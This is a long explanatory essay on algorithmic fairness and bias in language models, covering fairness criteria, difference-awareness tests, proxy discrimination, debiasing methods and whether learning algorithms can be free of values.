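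How strongly a ratio supports that suspicion depends partly on how one calculates it. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the program makes 100 mistakes of each kind in the first group and 40 of each kind in the second. The ratio between the two kinds of mistake is 1 in both groups if one counts mistakes, but if one compares error rates, it is 20% to 20% in the first group and 5% to 20% in the second. The program appears to treat the groups alike by only the first calculation, so a suspicious ratio is a reason to examine the program more closely before condemning it.

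Unequal error rates can also matter because of what happens to the people concerned. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which defendants with a high-risk rating receive a longer sentence. Suppose the sentence is 12 months for them and 4 months for everyone else. With false-positive rates of 20% and 5%, people who would not have reoffended serve 5.6 months on average in the first group and 4.4 months in the second. In general, the difference is

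(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × difference in false-positive rates

which here is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 months. Members of the first group who would not have reoffended therefore bear a heavier burden, even if the program's predictive value is the same for both groups.

The calculation depends on what the court does with the rating. If it gives high-risk defendants extra support instead of longer sentences, defendants wrongly rated high-risk may benefit from the mistake, and the second group could be the one with a complaint. This supports Hedden's distinction between a fair prediction and a fair decision. It also means a court cannot show that it uses a tool fairly by checking only the tool's calibration.

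Hellman adds that more accurate programs would reduce this kind of unfairness. She argues that developers avoid making them partly because they wrongly assume US law forbids any use of race. More accuracy would also ease the conflict between the criteria, because perfect prediction is one of the theorem's two exceptions.

### Why language models do not fit these criteria

The criteria assume that a program predicts one outcome for a definite population, and that someone can later check the result. Neither assumption holds when a language model drafts an email. Anthis and colleagues argue that, as a result, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose language model is fair, even by a single demanding criterion.

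No single population is the right one for testing a language model's fairness. A court can check a risk tool against the people in its own district, but a language model has users all over the world who ask it to do different things, and fairness in one place or task does not ensure fairness in another. Which information is relevant also depends on the task. Gender should make no difference to a loan decision, but a doctor who asks about treatment may need the model to consider whether the patient could be pregnant. Removing all information about gender from the model would make it worse at helping the doctor.

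Removing such information from the training text would also be very difficult. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, finds a trip to South America easy. If a developer replaced "Portugal" with "a country", readers would lose the hint that Alice could speak the language in Brazil.

Even if several models each pass a fairness test on their own, the system they form together may fail it. For example, one model may write a description that another turns into a picture.

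Their argument is not a mathematical proof, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone may develop a criterion that suits these systems better. The argument is convincing against general guarantees of fairness, but not against tests of particular uses. If a bank asks a language model to predict which borrowers will repay their loans, the bank can compare the model's error rates between groups, as it would for any other program.

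### Difference awareness

Many tests of language models change the group in a prompt and count any change in the answer as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions and found that 32 reward models for treating groups alike. Treating groups alike is often reasonable, but it sometimes leads to mistakes. Google's Gemini once produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and a model would be wrong to say that the military draft in the United States had applied equally to men and women.

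The researchers therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. In one legal question, a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the task is to pick which item the shop might refuse to let an applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The right answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

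They used two measures. The first, difference awareness, is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model chooses the right group:

DiffAware = right distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

The second, contextual awareness, tests whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

CtxtAware = right distinctions / (right distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

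Suppose a model chooses the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and chooses a group in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that guesses at random would score about a third on both.

Ten models from 2024 took the new tests. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older tests of fairness, where 1 is perfect, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models generally had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might now answer that neither women nor men were.

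Half of the eight sets test facts. The other half test values, so some of the answers scored as correct are open to dispute. In one set, the model must choose which group, Black or white Americans, there should be a greater effort to bring into a particular job, and "Black Americans" is scored as correct if they are underrepresented in it. Someone who opposes affirmative action could disagree without having overlooked any difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they advise developers to choose the sets that suit their purpose and generally not to average the scores.

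### Tests of newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four sets about values. They suggest that models, like the people Kahneman described, replace a hard question with an easier one, treating everyone alike rather than working out whether a difference between groups matters and what to do about it.

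Their remedy was to have the model first decide whether the situation called for treating groups differently, and then answer the question taking that decision into account. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, this produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods.

The improvement is weak evidence for their explanation, because a model can score higher on difference awareness just by distinguishing between groups more often, whether or not it should. Half of the questions in each set called for equal treatment, but in the first step, Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as calling for different treatment. GPT-5.6-Luna's figure ranged from 10.6% to 96.7% across the sets. The researchers also replaced these classifications with the correct ones, and then with the incorrect ones. In two of the four sets, this made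 little difference to the final answers, so the first step cannot have helped there by giving the models a better understanding of the situation.

They also found that in most of the models they could examine, patterns of internal activity leaned towards equal treatment by default. This fits their explanation, but also a simpler one, that post-training taught the models to treat groups alike.

Question format can also change the results. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed in how the prompt presented the options, for instance with letters or numbers, and in whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. Format typically explained 90% of the variation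 in difference awareness, and 55% to 61% of the variation in scores on BBQ, an older test of stereotypes.

These percentages compare the effect of format with the random variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same questions, so they do not show that format matters more than the choice of model. If format had no effect, chance would still produce a figure of about 19% on average in an experiment of this size.

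A model's bias score can depend on the format of the test. On BBQ's questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash scored 0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias. A change this small can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. In some categories, models moved across the whole ranking when the format changed.

Tang and colleagues propose watching how models behave in conversation instead. In their experiment, two copies of a model discuss a question. One is an ordinary assistant, and the other plays a character, such as a Black physician. The researchers measure how often a copy that disagrees with the other goes over to its position:

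shift rate = changes to the other copy's answer / occasions when the two disagreed

They then varied the character's race, age or gender and compared how often the models changed their answers, using 8 million conversations from eight openly available models. In the six comparisons that were statistically significant on all three sets of questions, models playing Black, older or female characters changed their answers less often than models playing white, young or male ones. All six came from a few of the models, mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families.

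This method does not depend on the researchers' view of the right answer to each question, and the agreement between the three sets makes it less likely that the results are an accident of one of them. But all the conversations used the same prompt format. Tang and colleagues argue that any general effect of the format cancels out, because they compare two rates measured in the same format. An effect on how the model responds to race or gender would not cancel out, and they did not repeat the conversations in other formats to check for one. It is also unclear who would be harmed by a model that is slightly more stubborn when it plays an older character.

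A company with a particular use in mind, such as ranking job applications, can avoid some of these difficulties by testing the model with the prompts it will use. Later it can also check how well the people it hired have done.

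## Methods of reducing bias and what they leave behind

The simplest way to stop a program from basing decisions about people on age, gender or race is to delete that information from its data. This often achieves little, because other features carry much of the same information. Developers can also change the examples a program learns from, penalise unequal results during training, edit a model's internal representations or reword its prompt. Most of these methods have reduced some bias on some test, but several have made other errors worse.

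### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Johnson returns to the program that predicts whether people are good with computers. Suppose the engineer deletes everyone's age and instead records how much they trust Fox News, an American television channel whose viewers had a median age of 65 in 2016. The twelve people in her records rate their trust from 0 to 100 (these figures are invented, like the ages):

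- Good with computers: 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55
- Bad with computers: 35, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90

Jan, the elderly colleague who wanted to join a video call, gives a rating of 78. The five nearest ratings (80, 75, 70, 90 and 60) all belong to people who are bad with computers, so the program labels her bad with computers, although it has no information about her age.

Deleting age changes the result for some individuals. A 72-year-old with a rating of 22 now counts as good with computers, and a 25-year-old with a rating of 78 counts as bad. But if older people tend to trust the channel more, they will still get the unfavourable label more often.

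Training keeps whatever helps to predict the labels, so if age helps and the engineer removes it, the next most useful features will often correlate with age. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. People can reason in the same way. A colleague who has never thought about Jan's age may know that she trusts Fox News and conclude that she needs help with the call. Persuading him that older people are good with computers would not change his mind, because his conclusion does not depend on a belief about older people.

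Banning proxies one at a time does not solve the problem. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) points out that if a lender forbids its program to use postcodes, training will find other features that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well.

Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and some feature is twice as common among women as among men. The odds that an applicant with this feature is a woman are 2 to 1. If an applicant has three such features, and they occur independently within each sex, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. With ten such features, it is 99.9%. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider the extreme case in criminal sentencing, where a tool that is not given race learns a perfect proxy for it. Excluding race then makes no difference to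 the tool's predictions.

### Accuracy by an unfair standard

The engineer could delete every feature that correlates with age, but she might have little left to predict with. Johnson gives the example of a philosophy hiring committee that tries to be fair by removing names from applications and relying on publication records, which look objective. However, women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14% to 16% of the papers in philosophy journals, so relying on publications will disadvantage them. If the committee ignores publications, it loses what seems a reasonable way to recognise good candidates, and other criteria may well have the same problem.

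Johnson's dilemma is that the more proxies people remove from a decision procedure, the less accurate it is likely to become. She adds that injustice has also shaped the standard we use to judge accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for tenure, and half of each group deserve it. A biased committee gives it to 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A program that predicted success for every man and failure for every woman would be right about 60 men and 60 women, or 60% of the time. But if its task were to predict who deserved tenure, it would be right only 50% of the time. Removing gender from this program would lower its accuracy by ten points if we measured it against the committee's decisions, but not at all if we measured it against who deserved tenure.

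Developers usually have records of who got tenure but not of who deserved it. They could choose another measure of success, but Johnson notes that any alternative would contain its own disputable assumptions. She concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. This seems right, because an algorithm can't supply the standard for measuring its own accuracy.

Accuracy and fairness conflict mainly when the data are a correct record of an unjust situation, so removing a feature does not always create the dilemma. For example, if the engineer collected her records at the library on the day of the social media lesson, age predicts skill much better in her sample than elsewhere. Removing age could make the program more accurate for other people.

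### What makes a feature a proxy

Almost every feature correlates at least slightly with age, gender or race, so developers who want to remove proxies need a way to decide which features count. In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson (2024) asks what it means for a program that has access only to neutral-looking features to use one as a proxy for a group. Hellman sorts the existing answers into three kinds and tests them on the same examples.

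The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but its program uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Say that 30% of people with the gene and 10% of people without it make a claim, whether or not they belong to the group. If 80% of members and 2% of non-members have the gene, then 26% of members will make a claim, compared with 10.4% of non-members. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with the gene, so it is a proxy by this test, and most people would agree.

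The statistical test works less well for postcodes. Suppose a bank's program has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and so turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Postcodes also correlate with wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. Under the test, postcodes are therefore not a proxy for race, though they are the standard example of one.

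On Johnson's own account, a program uses a feature as a proxy if a history of discrimination against a group explains why the program selects the people it does. Postcodes count as proxies if, as is plausible, past discrimination explains why people of different races live in different places. The account does not even require the feature to correlate with race today. But the Facebook group probably does not count, since people with a genetic disease would want each other's support even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

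The US constitutional test for discrimination depends on intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law discriminated by sex only if legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this test, the features a program uses would almost never count as proxies, because developers rarely choose features in order to exclude anyone.

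| When a feature is a proxy | Facebook group for genes | Postcode for race |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts only through the protected attribute | Yes | No |
| Past discrimination explains whom it selects | Probably not | Yes |
| Someone chose it in order to select by the attribute | No | No |

Hellman thinks that each of the three answers fits some ordinary use of the word "proxy", and that the word's meaning cannot settle which is correct. In her view, people who call a feature a proxy usually want to know whether using it should be treated like using the protected attribute. If it should, using the feature requires a strong justification but may still be permissible. Whether the two should be treated alike depends on what makes discrimination wrong and why the law protects the attribute.

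Hellman also objects to Johnson's method. Johnson tests her account on cases that feel morally dubious, assuming that the feature in such a case must have a significant connection to the protected group. Hellman replies that these reactions may instead reflect our views about which features the law ought to treat like race. Her objection weakens Johnson's claim to have found what a proxy really is. History may still be the right thing to look at in some cases, for instance if racial discrimination is especially bad because it adds to earlier injustice.

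Discrimination is usually thought to be either direct, when someone acts on the protected attribute itself, or indirect, when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen also argue that the existing categories are not enough, because some algorithmic discrimination is neither and belongs to a third category.

Software can't give developers a complete list of proxies from the data alone. It can measure correlations, but those would make nearly every feature suspect. Developers need information from outside the data set to determine whether past discrimination explains a correlation.

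### Using the attribute openly

Hiding an attribute can also prevent a program from correcting an unfairness. Suppose test preparation, which men have had more access to, adds five points to men's scores on average but does not make anyone a better student. A woman who scores 67 is then as promising as a man who scores 72. A program given only the scores must rank the man higher, but if it is also given each applicant's gender, it can learn that the same score indicates a stronger student when the applicant is a woman.

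Johnson agrees with the suggestion that ignoring sensitive features may be misguided, and that developers could let a program use them to counterbalance the effects of proxies. She follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that ending racial injustice requires policies that take race into account. Johnson leaves the details for later work.

Using gender helps in this example because the test scores are distorted but the later outcomes are not. In the tenure example, the outcomes were distorted, so a program that knew applicants' gender would learn to expect less of women. Developers who give a program a sensitive attribute such as gender therefore have to know which part of their data is distorted. If they are wrong, adding the attribute may make the program more biased.

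The law may also restrict attempts to reduce bias. In the United States, anyone who treats people differently by race or sex has to meet a high standard of justification, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in university admissions. Hellman writes that universities are now considering favouring applicants who are the first in their family to go to college instead, partly because this would admit more students from underrepresented minorities. In a July 2025 memorandum, the US attorney general stated that neutral criteria break federal law if institutions adopt them to advantage or disadvantage people by race. So what makes a feature a proxy also affects which remedies are legal.

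### Changing the examples or the training goal

Another approach is to change the data so that the sensitive feature no longer predicts anything. Johnson imagines a program that learns to judge who is suitable to be US president from past candidates' skin tone and how femininely they dressed. It would learn to reject anyone in a dress. If its developers added enough examples of presidents who dressed femininely, clothing would no longer predict suitability, and the program would have to rely on something else.

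Adding records can correct a stereotype for people of one age but not for people a few years older. In the engineer's original records, four of the five people nearest in age to a 72-year-old were bad with computers. If she adds two people who are good with computers, aged 72 and 73, the five nearest are now 72, 71, 73, 70 and 74. Three of them are good with computers, so the program changes its answer. For an 80-year-old, however, the five nearest are 78, 85, 74, 73 and 72. Three of these are bad with computers, so the program still labels this person bad with computers.

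The new records also lead the program to label every 72-year-old good with computers. If most 72-year-olds need help, it will be wrong about more of them than before, which is the accuracy dilemma again. Johnson adds that developers can invent examples for a data set, but the real pattern would change only if voters elected different presidents, and the biases the program learned are part of the reason they have not. The effects of changing the data are also hard to predict in language models, as the experiment that left out text from Reddit showed.

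Developers can leave the data alone and change what training rewards. They can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that training reduces

error rate + λ × difference in false-positive rates between groups

where λ is a number that the developers choose. Suppose program A is wrong about 10% of people and its false-positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, while program B is wrong about 12% and its rates differ by 3 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.115 for A and 0.123 for B, so training prefers A. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.175 and 0.135, so it prefers B.

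This method makes the trade-off explicit, since λ sets how many extra errors the developers will accept for a smaller gap. But it reduces only the gap they chose to include. Program B may have less equal predictive values than A, because the fairness criteria can conflict. The penalty also applies only to the training data, so the gap may return when a city with a different population uses the program. And the developers need to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, so they can't use this method if they have deleted that information.

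### Removing a direction inside the model

Word embeddings offered what seemed to be a more precise remedy. Researchers can find a direction among the word vectors that runs from male words such as "he" to female words such as "she". They can then remove from every other word whatever lies along that direction:

new vector = v − (v · g) g

Here v is the word's vector, g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, and v · g measures how far v extends in that direction.

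In a made-up example, each word has two numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.7), "receptionist" is (0.5, 0.8) and "captain" is (−0.5, −0.6). The formula sets the first number to zero, so the words become (0, 0.7), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.6). None of them now leans towards "he" or "she", but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain" because the second number also reflects who usually does these jobs.

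In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found this problem in real embeddings. Removing the gender direction had improved the usual measure of bias, but words with a female stereotype were still close to one another, as were words with a male stereotype, and a simple classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models while they are running. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it on four families of bias: errors of judgement such as anchoring, sensitivity to how information is presented, social stereotypes, and habits of answering such as choosing the first option. For each family, they wrote pairs of prompts that described the same shortcut, with one encouraging the model to trust it and the other advising against it. They calculated a direction from the differences in the model's internal activity between the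 two prompts, then subtracted that direction while the model answered questions.

Steering the models reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, so more than two-thirds remained. Llama still did almost as well as before on 25 tests of other abilities, but Qwen's performance fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers steered it away from judgement biases.

The prompts may be partly responsible. To find the direction for judgement biases, Huang and colleagues told the models that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict what will happen. This is poor advice for a problem about base rates, where a good forecaster should consider similar cases. A direction derived from it could lead a model to disregard useful evidence.

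A simple classifier could also identify from the models' internal activity which of the two prompts they had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. This is weak evidence that the models represent the biases themselves, because the prompts differed in wording and the classifier may have detected that difference. The fall in biased answers is better evidence, since the wording of the two prompts could not have caused it directly.

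### Telling a model to be rational

Most users can't edit a model's internal activity, but they can change the prompt. Bini and colleagues added one sentence to their questions, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory. Across twelve models from 2022 to 2024, this raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second result could more easily be due to chance. Asking the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points.

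These improvements are small, given that the advanced models gave the typical human answer to many of the preference questions more than half the time. They may also overstate how much the models' reasoning improved, because the sentence named the theory the researchers used to score the preference questions. Part of the gain could come from models doing what the prompt asked.

More detailed help did not work better. On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not reduce the biases. They then tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors, with an instruction to avoid those errors. Rational answers fell by about 29 points, and human-like answers rose by about 20.

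Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary may instead have made the human answers more likely by describing them. The prompt contained a detailed account of how people choose, followed by a single sentence asking the model to do something else. Researchers could test this by giving the models an equally long text on another subject.

Huang and colleagues also found that debiasing prompts can make bias worse. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen with prompts against each family of bias. Scores improved by 40.5 points for habits of answering and 5.9 for social bias, but worsened by 4.4 for judgement biases. Each figure is the difference in score between a neutral prompt and one that encouraged the bias, so the figures do not show how much adding a warning to an ordinary prompt would help.

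One reason for the difference may be that some biases are easier to correct with an instruction. A model can stop favouring the first option on a list by giving less weight to order. To correct for base-rate neglect, it has to give the base rate the right weight, which a general warning about shortcuts does not specify.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing more than once and taking the average. Jhang tested whether models can do something similar by asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. For the chance that Tomasz, the hiker, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is

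0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%

When asked for a single estimate, the same model had answered 2%.

The effect of this method varied by model and task. In one test, the prompt said that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. Asking for weighted estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer. A later experiment with four other models compared four kinds of prompt on problems that have a right answer. The figures are average errors in percentage points, except in the last row, which gives the difference between answers to two descriptions of the same facts.

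| | One estimate | Arithmetic in steps | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Framing problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between framings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weighted estimates doubled the error on base-rate problems but greatly reduced it on framing problems. Jhang also separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Ignoring the weights the models supplied and taking a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, while asking for weights raised the errors by 2 to 4 points. The request itself therefore seems to have made the models' estimates worse.

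The comparison with people is loose, because a model writes its five estimates in a single answer, with the earlier ones in its context when it writes the later ones. The estimates may all share the same mistake, which averaging would not remove.

Asking models for the arithmetic in steps worked best on both kinds of problem, but the steps have to suit the problem. In an earlier experiment, Jhang asked models to write a starting estimate, then how far the evidence should move it, and then the result. These steps suit base-rate problems, where they reduced Nemotron 3.5's average error from 24 points to 17 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 25. On the framing problems, which only require a weighted average of two groups, GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 14 points to 28.

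### Withholding information

Telling a model to ignore a detail leaves that detail in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried withholding the information from the model that decides. They gave a Qwen model and a GPT model a tool for questioning a fresh copy of themselves. A model considering a job applicant, for example, can rewrite the case without race and gender, send it to the copy, and see what it would have decided without that information.

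Both models used the tool sensibly. They mostly left the detail to be ignored out of the question they sent to the copy, and they mostly accepted the copy's decision even though they had been given the full case. People cannot consult a copy of themselves that hasn't seen the detail. A judge who has read an inadmissible confession, for example, can try to imagine not having read it.

Like deleting an attribute from a data set, this method can leave in other details that reveal what was removed. If the rewritten case still mentions a women's college or quotes the applicant in African American English, the copy may respond to those details. The model that rewrites the case also has to identify them, and models often fail to treat such cues as sensitive.

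The method seems better suited to random anchors, which have no proxies. If a prompt contains an irrelevant number, a copy of the model that gets the question without the number cannot be anchored by it, and the difference between the copy's answer and the original answer shows how much the number influenced the original. To avoid hindsight bias, a copy could judge a doctor's decision using only the notes made before the patient died. The model would still have to remove every hint of the outcome. It would also have to decide which details are irrelevant, and a sales figure in a prompt may be a distracting anchor or the best evidence available.

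### Better scores and smaller biases

A method can improve a test score without making a model less biased in use. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues asked five models 937 yes-or-no questions. They then repeated each question with an added sentence suggesting an answer, for instance by saying that the user thought it was right, a recent news article had said so, or everyone else had chosen it. This made the models less accurate. Next, they had a reasoning model write a warning about the bias in each prompt and placed it after the suggestion. Average accuracy improved, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 scored higher than they had without any suggestion.

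That last result should be read with caution, because there were only two options and the suggested answer was always wrong. A model that responded to every warning by choosing the other option would have answered every question correctly, whatever the question was. If a real user's suggestions were right 80% of the time, the same model would be right only 20% of the time. The experiment does not show that the models did this, but it does not rule it out. Including some correct suggestions would have shown whether the warnings helped the models tell good suggestions from bad ones or just made them reject suggestions more often.

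The warnings helped least when the user politely gave an opinion and asked what the model thought. The reasoning model was also worst at detecting this bias, and often classified such prompts as unbiased. This kind of prompt is probably also the most common of the three in ordinary conversation.

The formula behind a score can mislead as well. To measure whether a model favours the first option on a list, Huang and colleagues used

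1 − 2 × |share of first options chosen − 0.5|

The questions often had more than two options, and a model that chose at random would pick the first one 36.8% of the time, which scores 0.74 by this formula. A model that picked the first option half the time would get a perfect 1, although it favours that option. The models picked it about 78% of the time, so a large improvement in the score probably means less bias, but the highest score does not mean that none is left.

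Models often repeat a number from the prompt when they should be calculating a probability. Jhang found that changing the answer scale nearly eliminated this but made the answers less accurate. On base-rate problems stated in percentages, four models repeated a number in 31% of their answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and in fewer than 1% on a scale from 0 to 13, but their average error was 6.8 points higher on the shorter scale. The models may have stopped repeating the numbers only because a figure like 80 does not fit on a scale that ends at 13.

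Tests can also leave out the conditions that produce a bias. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied language models that decide which job applicants to interview. In simple test prompts, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to be enough to prevent bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, its culture and a requirement to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even with such instructions. The differences favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so developers who tested only for bias against Black applicants or women would have missed them.

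Karvonen and Marks then removed the directions for race and gender from the models' internal activity, and the differences fell below 2.5% in every setting they tried. This is compatible with what Gonen and Goldberg found in word embeddings, because Gonen and Goldberg looked for any remaining trace of gender, while Karvonen and Marks looked at decisions. A model may retain information that would reveal an applicant's gender without using it to choose whom to interview. It may also use that information in some other task, which a test of hiring decisions would not detect.

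## Whether a learning algorithm can be free of values

Developers who reduce a bias have to decide which biases matter and how many new errors they will accept in return. Yet in a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 40% of respondents believed that programs can make decisions free of human bias. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson sets aside the injustice recorded in data and the commercial pressure on engineers to ask whether an algorithm could be free of values even in principle. She concludes that even a superhuman engineer, unaffected by such pressure, could not build a useful algorithm without relying on social or ethical values.

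### What the value-free ideal allows

The value-free ideal is the view that moral, social and political values should play no part in drawing conclusions from evidence. Its defenders accept that these values may guide scientists when they choose a problem, decide how to treat the people they study, or apply their results. They also accept that evidence alone never settles a conclusion, so they allow epistemic values, meaning qualities thought to help a theory get at the truth. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave a standard list in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Under the ideal, an engineer may prefer one model to another because it is simpler, but not because its results will please her employer.

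The value-free ideal is a standard to aim at, so scientists' frequent failure to meet it does not refute it. Brown argues in *For Values in Science* (2024) that even a proof that nobody could meet it would not refute it. A hospital, for example, will never prevent every infection, but it is still right to try. This is a problem for Johnson's argument that because algorithms cannot be value-free, it is not true that they ought to be. Engineers who cannot remove every value might still have a duty to remove as many as they can. A critic of the ideal therefore has to show that values sometimes belong in inference, not only that they are hard to keep out.

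### Johnson's argument from underdetermination

Johnson's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The data a program learns from always fit more than one conclusion.
2. To reach a conclusion, the program must therefore rely on something besides the data.
3. Nobody can cleanly separate the epistemic values that could play this role from social and political ones.
4. So social and political values are part of how the program reaches its conclusions.

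The four rules about oatmeal illustrate the first two premises. Assuming that the future will resemble the past does not close the gap, because things can resemble one another in countless ways. (That assumption may not be innocent either. Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that it helps to erode human agency.)

The third premise is the controversial one. Johnson takes it from the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list with values drawn from feminist work on science, such as novelty, usefulness for human needs, and a willingness to recognise many kinds of things. The lists can conflict, since consistency favours theories that fit what scientists already accept and novelty favours theories that depart from it. Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's comparison, one about how people justify their choice of values and one about what those values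 consist of.

The justification argument starts with the need for a reason to prefer consistency to novelty. Feminist scientists may prefer novelty because accepted theories have helped keep women subordinate. Longino argues that preferring consistency in those circumstances amounts to accepting that subordination. Anyone who defends consistency as an epistemic value, and rejects novelty because it is not one, still has to explain why only epistemic values should count. Engineers make similar choices. A straight-line model is simpler than one that can follow any curve, but the flexible model may capture differences that the simple one misses. Johnson thinks engineers who have to justify their choice will eventually appeal to the program's purpose, which depends on social aims.

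The constitutive argument is that a value like simplicity takes on social content from the world in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on driving showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the proper dose. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

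Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity, since a theory with one kind of human body is simpler than a theory with two. Because society treated men as the standard, the one kind was male. If society had treated women as the standard, the same preference would have favoured women. She accepts that researchers could have used an equal sample, but says that this would also have reflected a social value, equality.

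The example is weaker than it looks. The single dose also failed on accuracy, and a researcher with no interest in equality could have discovered this by measuring how much of the drug remained in women's blood. Social attitudes may best explain why the dose went uncorrected for twenty years, but a defender of the value-free ideal can reply that deciding what to investigate is not part of inference.

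That reply requires the defender to say what makes a value epistemic. On one influential definition, which Brown discusses, a value is epistemic if it helps people find the truth in a particular setting. A concern for women's health would probably have led researchers to the right dose sooner, so it would have been an epistemic value by this definition. The defender could say that the concern would only have prompted the measurements, which would have settled the question, but that answer requires a different definition.

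### Epistemic reasons for an algorithm's design

Sterkenburg objects that Johnson's argument overlooks the good epistemic reasons engineers often have for their design choices. He focuses on the learning algorithm itself, the procedure that turns training data into a trained model, and asks what reasons people have for designing it as they do.

People can make assumptions about a particular subject for epistemic reasons, because they think the assumptions are true and not because they want them to be. For example, a chemist who finds that a sample of some salt forms crystals of a certain shape may conclude that other samples will too. She relies on the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic shape, which she believes although one sample cannot prove it. Similarly, the engineers who wrote the program for reading postcodes built in what they knew about the shapes of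 digits.

General learning rules can also have an epistemic justification. One argument for keeping beliefs consistent with the laws of probability is about betting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. Given these beliefs, they should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it does not. If they buy both, they will spend $1.20 and get back one dollar, whatever the weather. Some critics reply that losing money is a practical problem, not an epistemic one, and more recent arguments appeal to accuracy instead. Sterkenburg argues that philosophers and theorists developed these arguments without any particular society in mind, and that an engineer can rely on them anywhere.

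Johnson might answer that every such justification eventually runs out of reasons. As Hume argued, people cannot prove from experience that experience is a good guide to the future. She suggests that people have to stop asking for reasons at some point, and that where to stop is a practical decision that depends on values. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume is right, social values cannot provide the missing justification either, since that would solve Hume's problem. He adds that Johnson's suggestion assumes that designers must actively decide where to stop, which would need its own argument.

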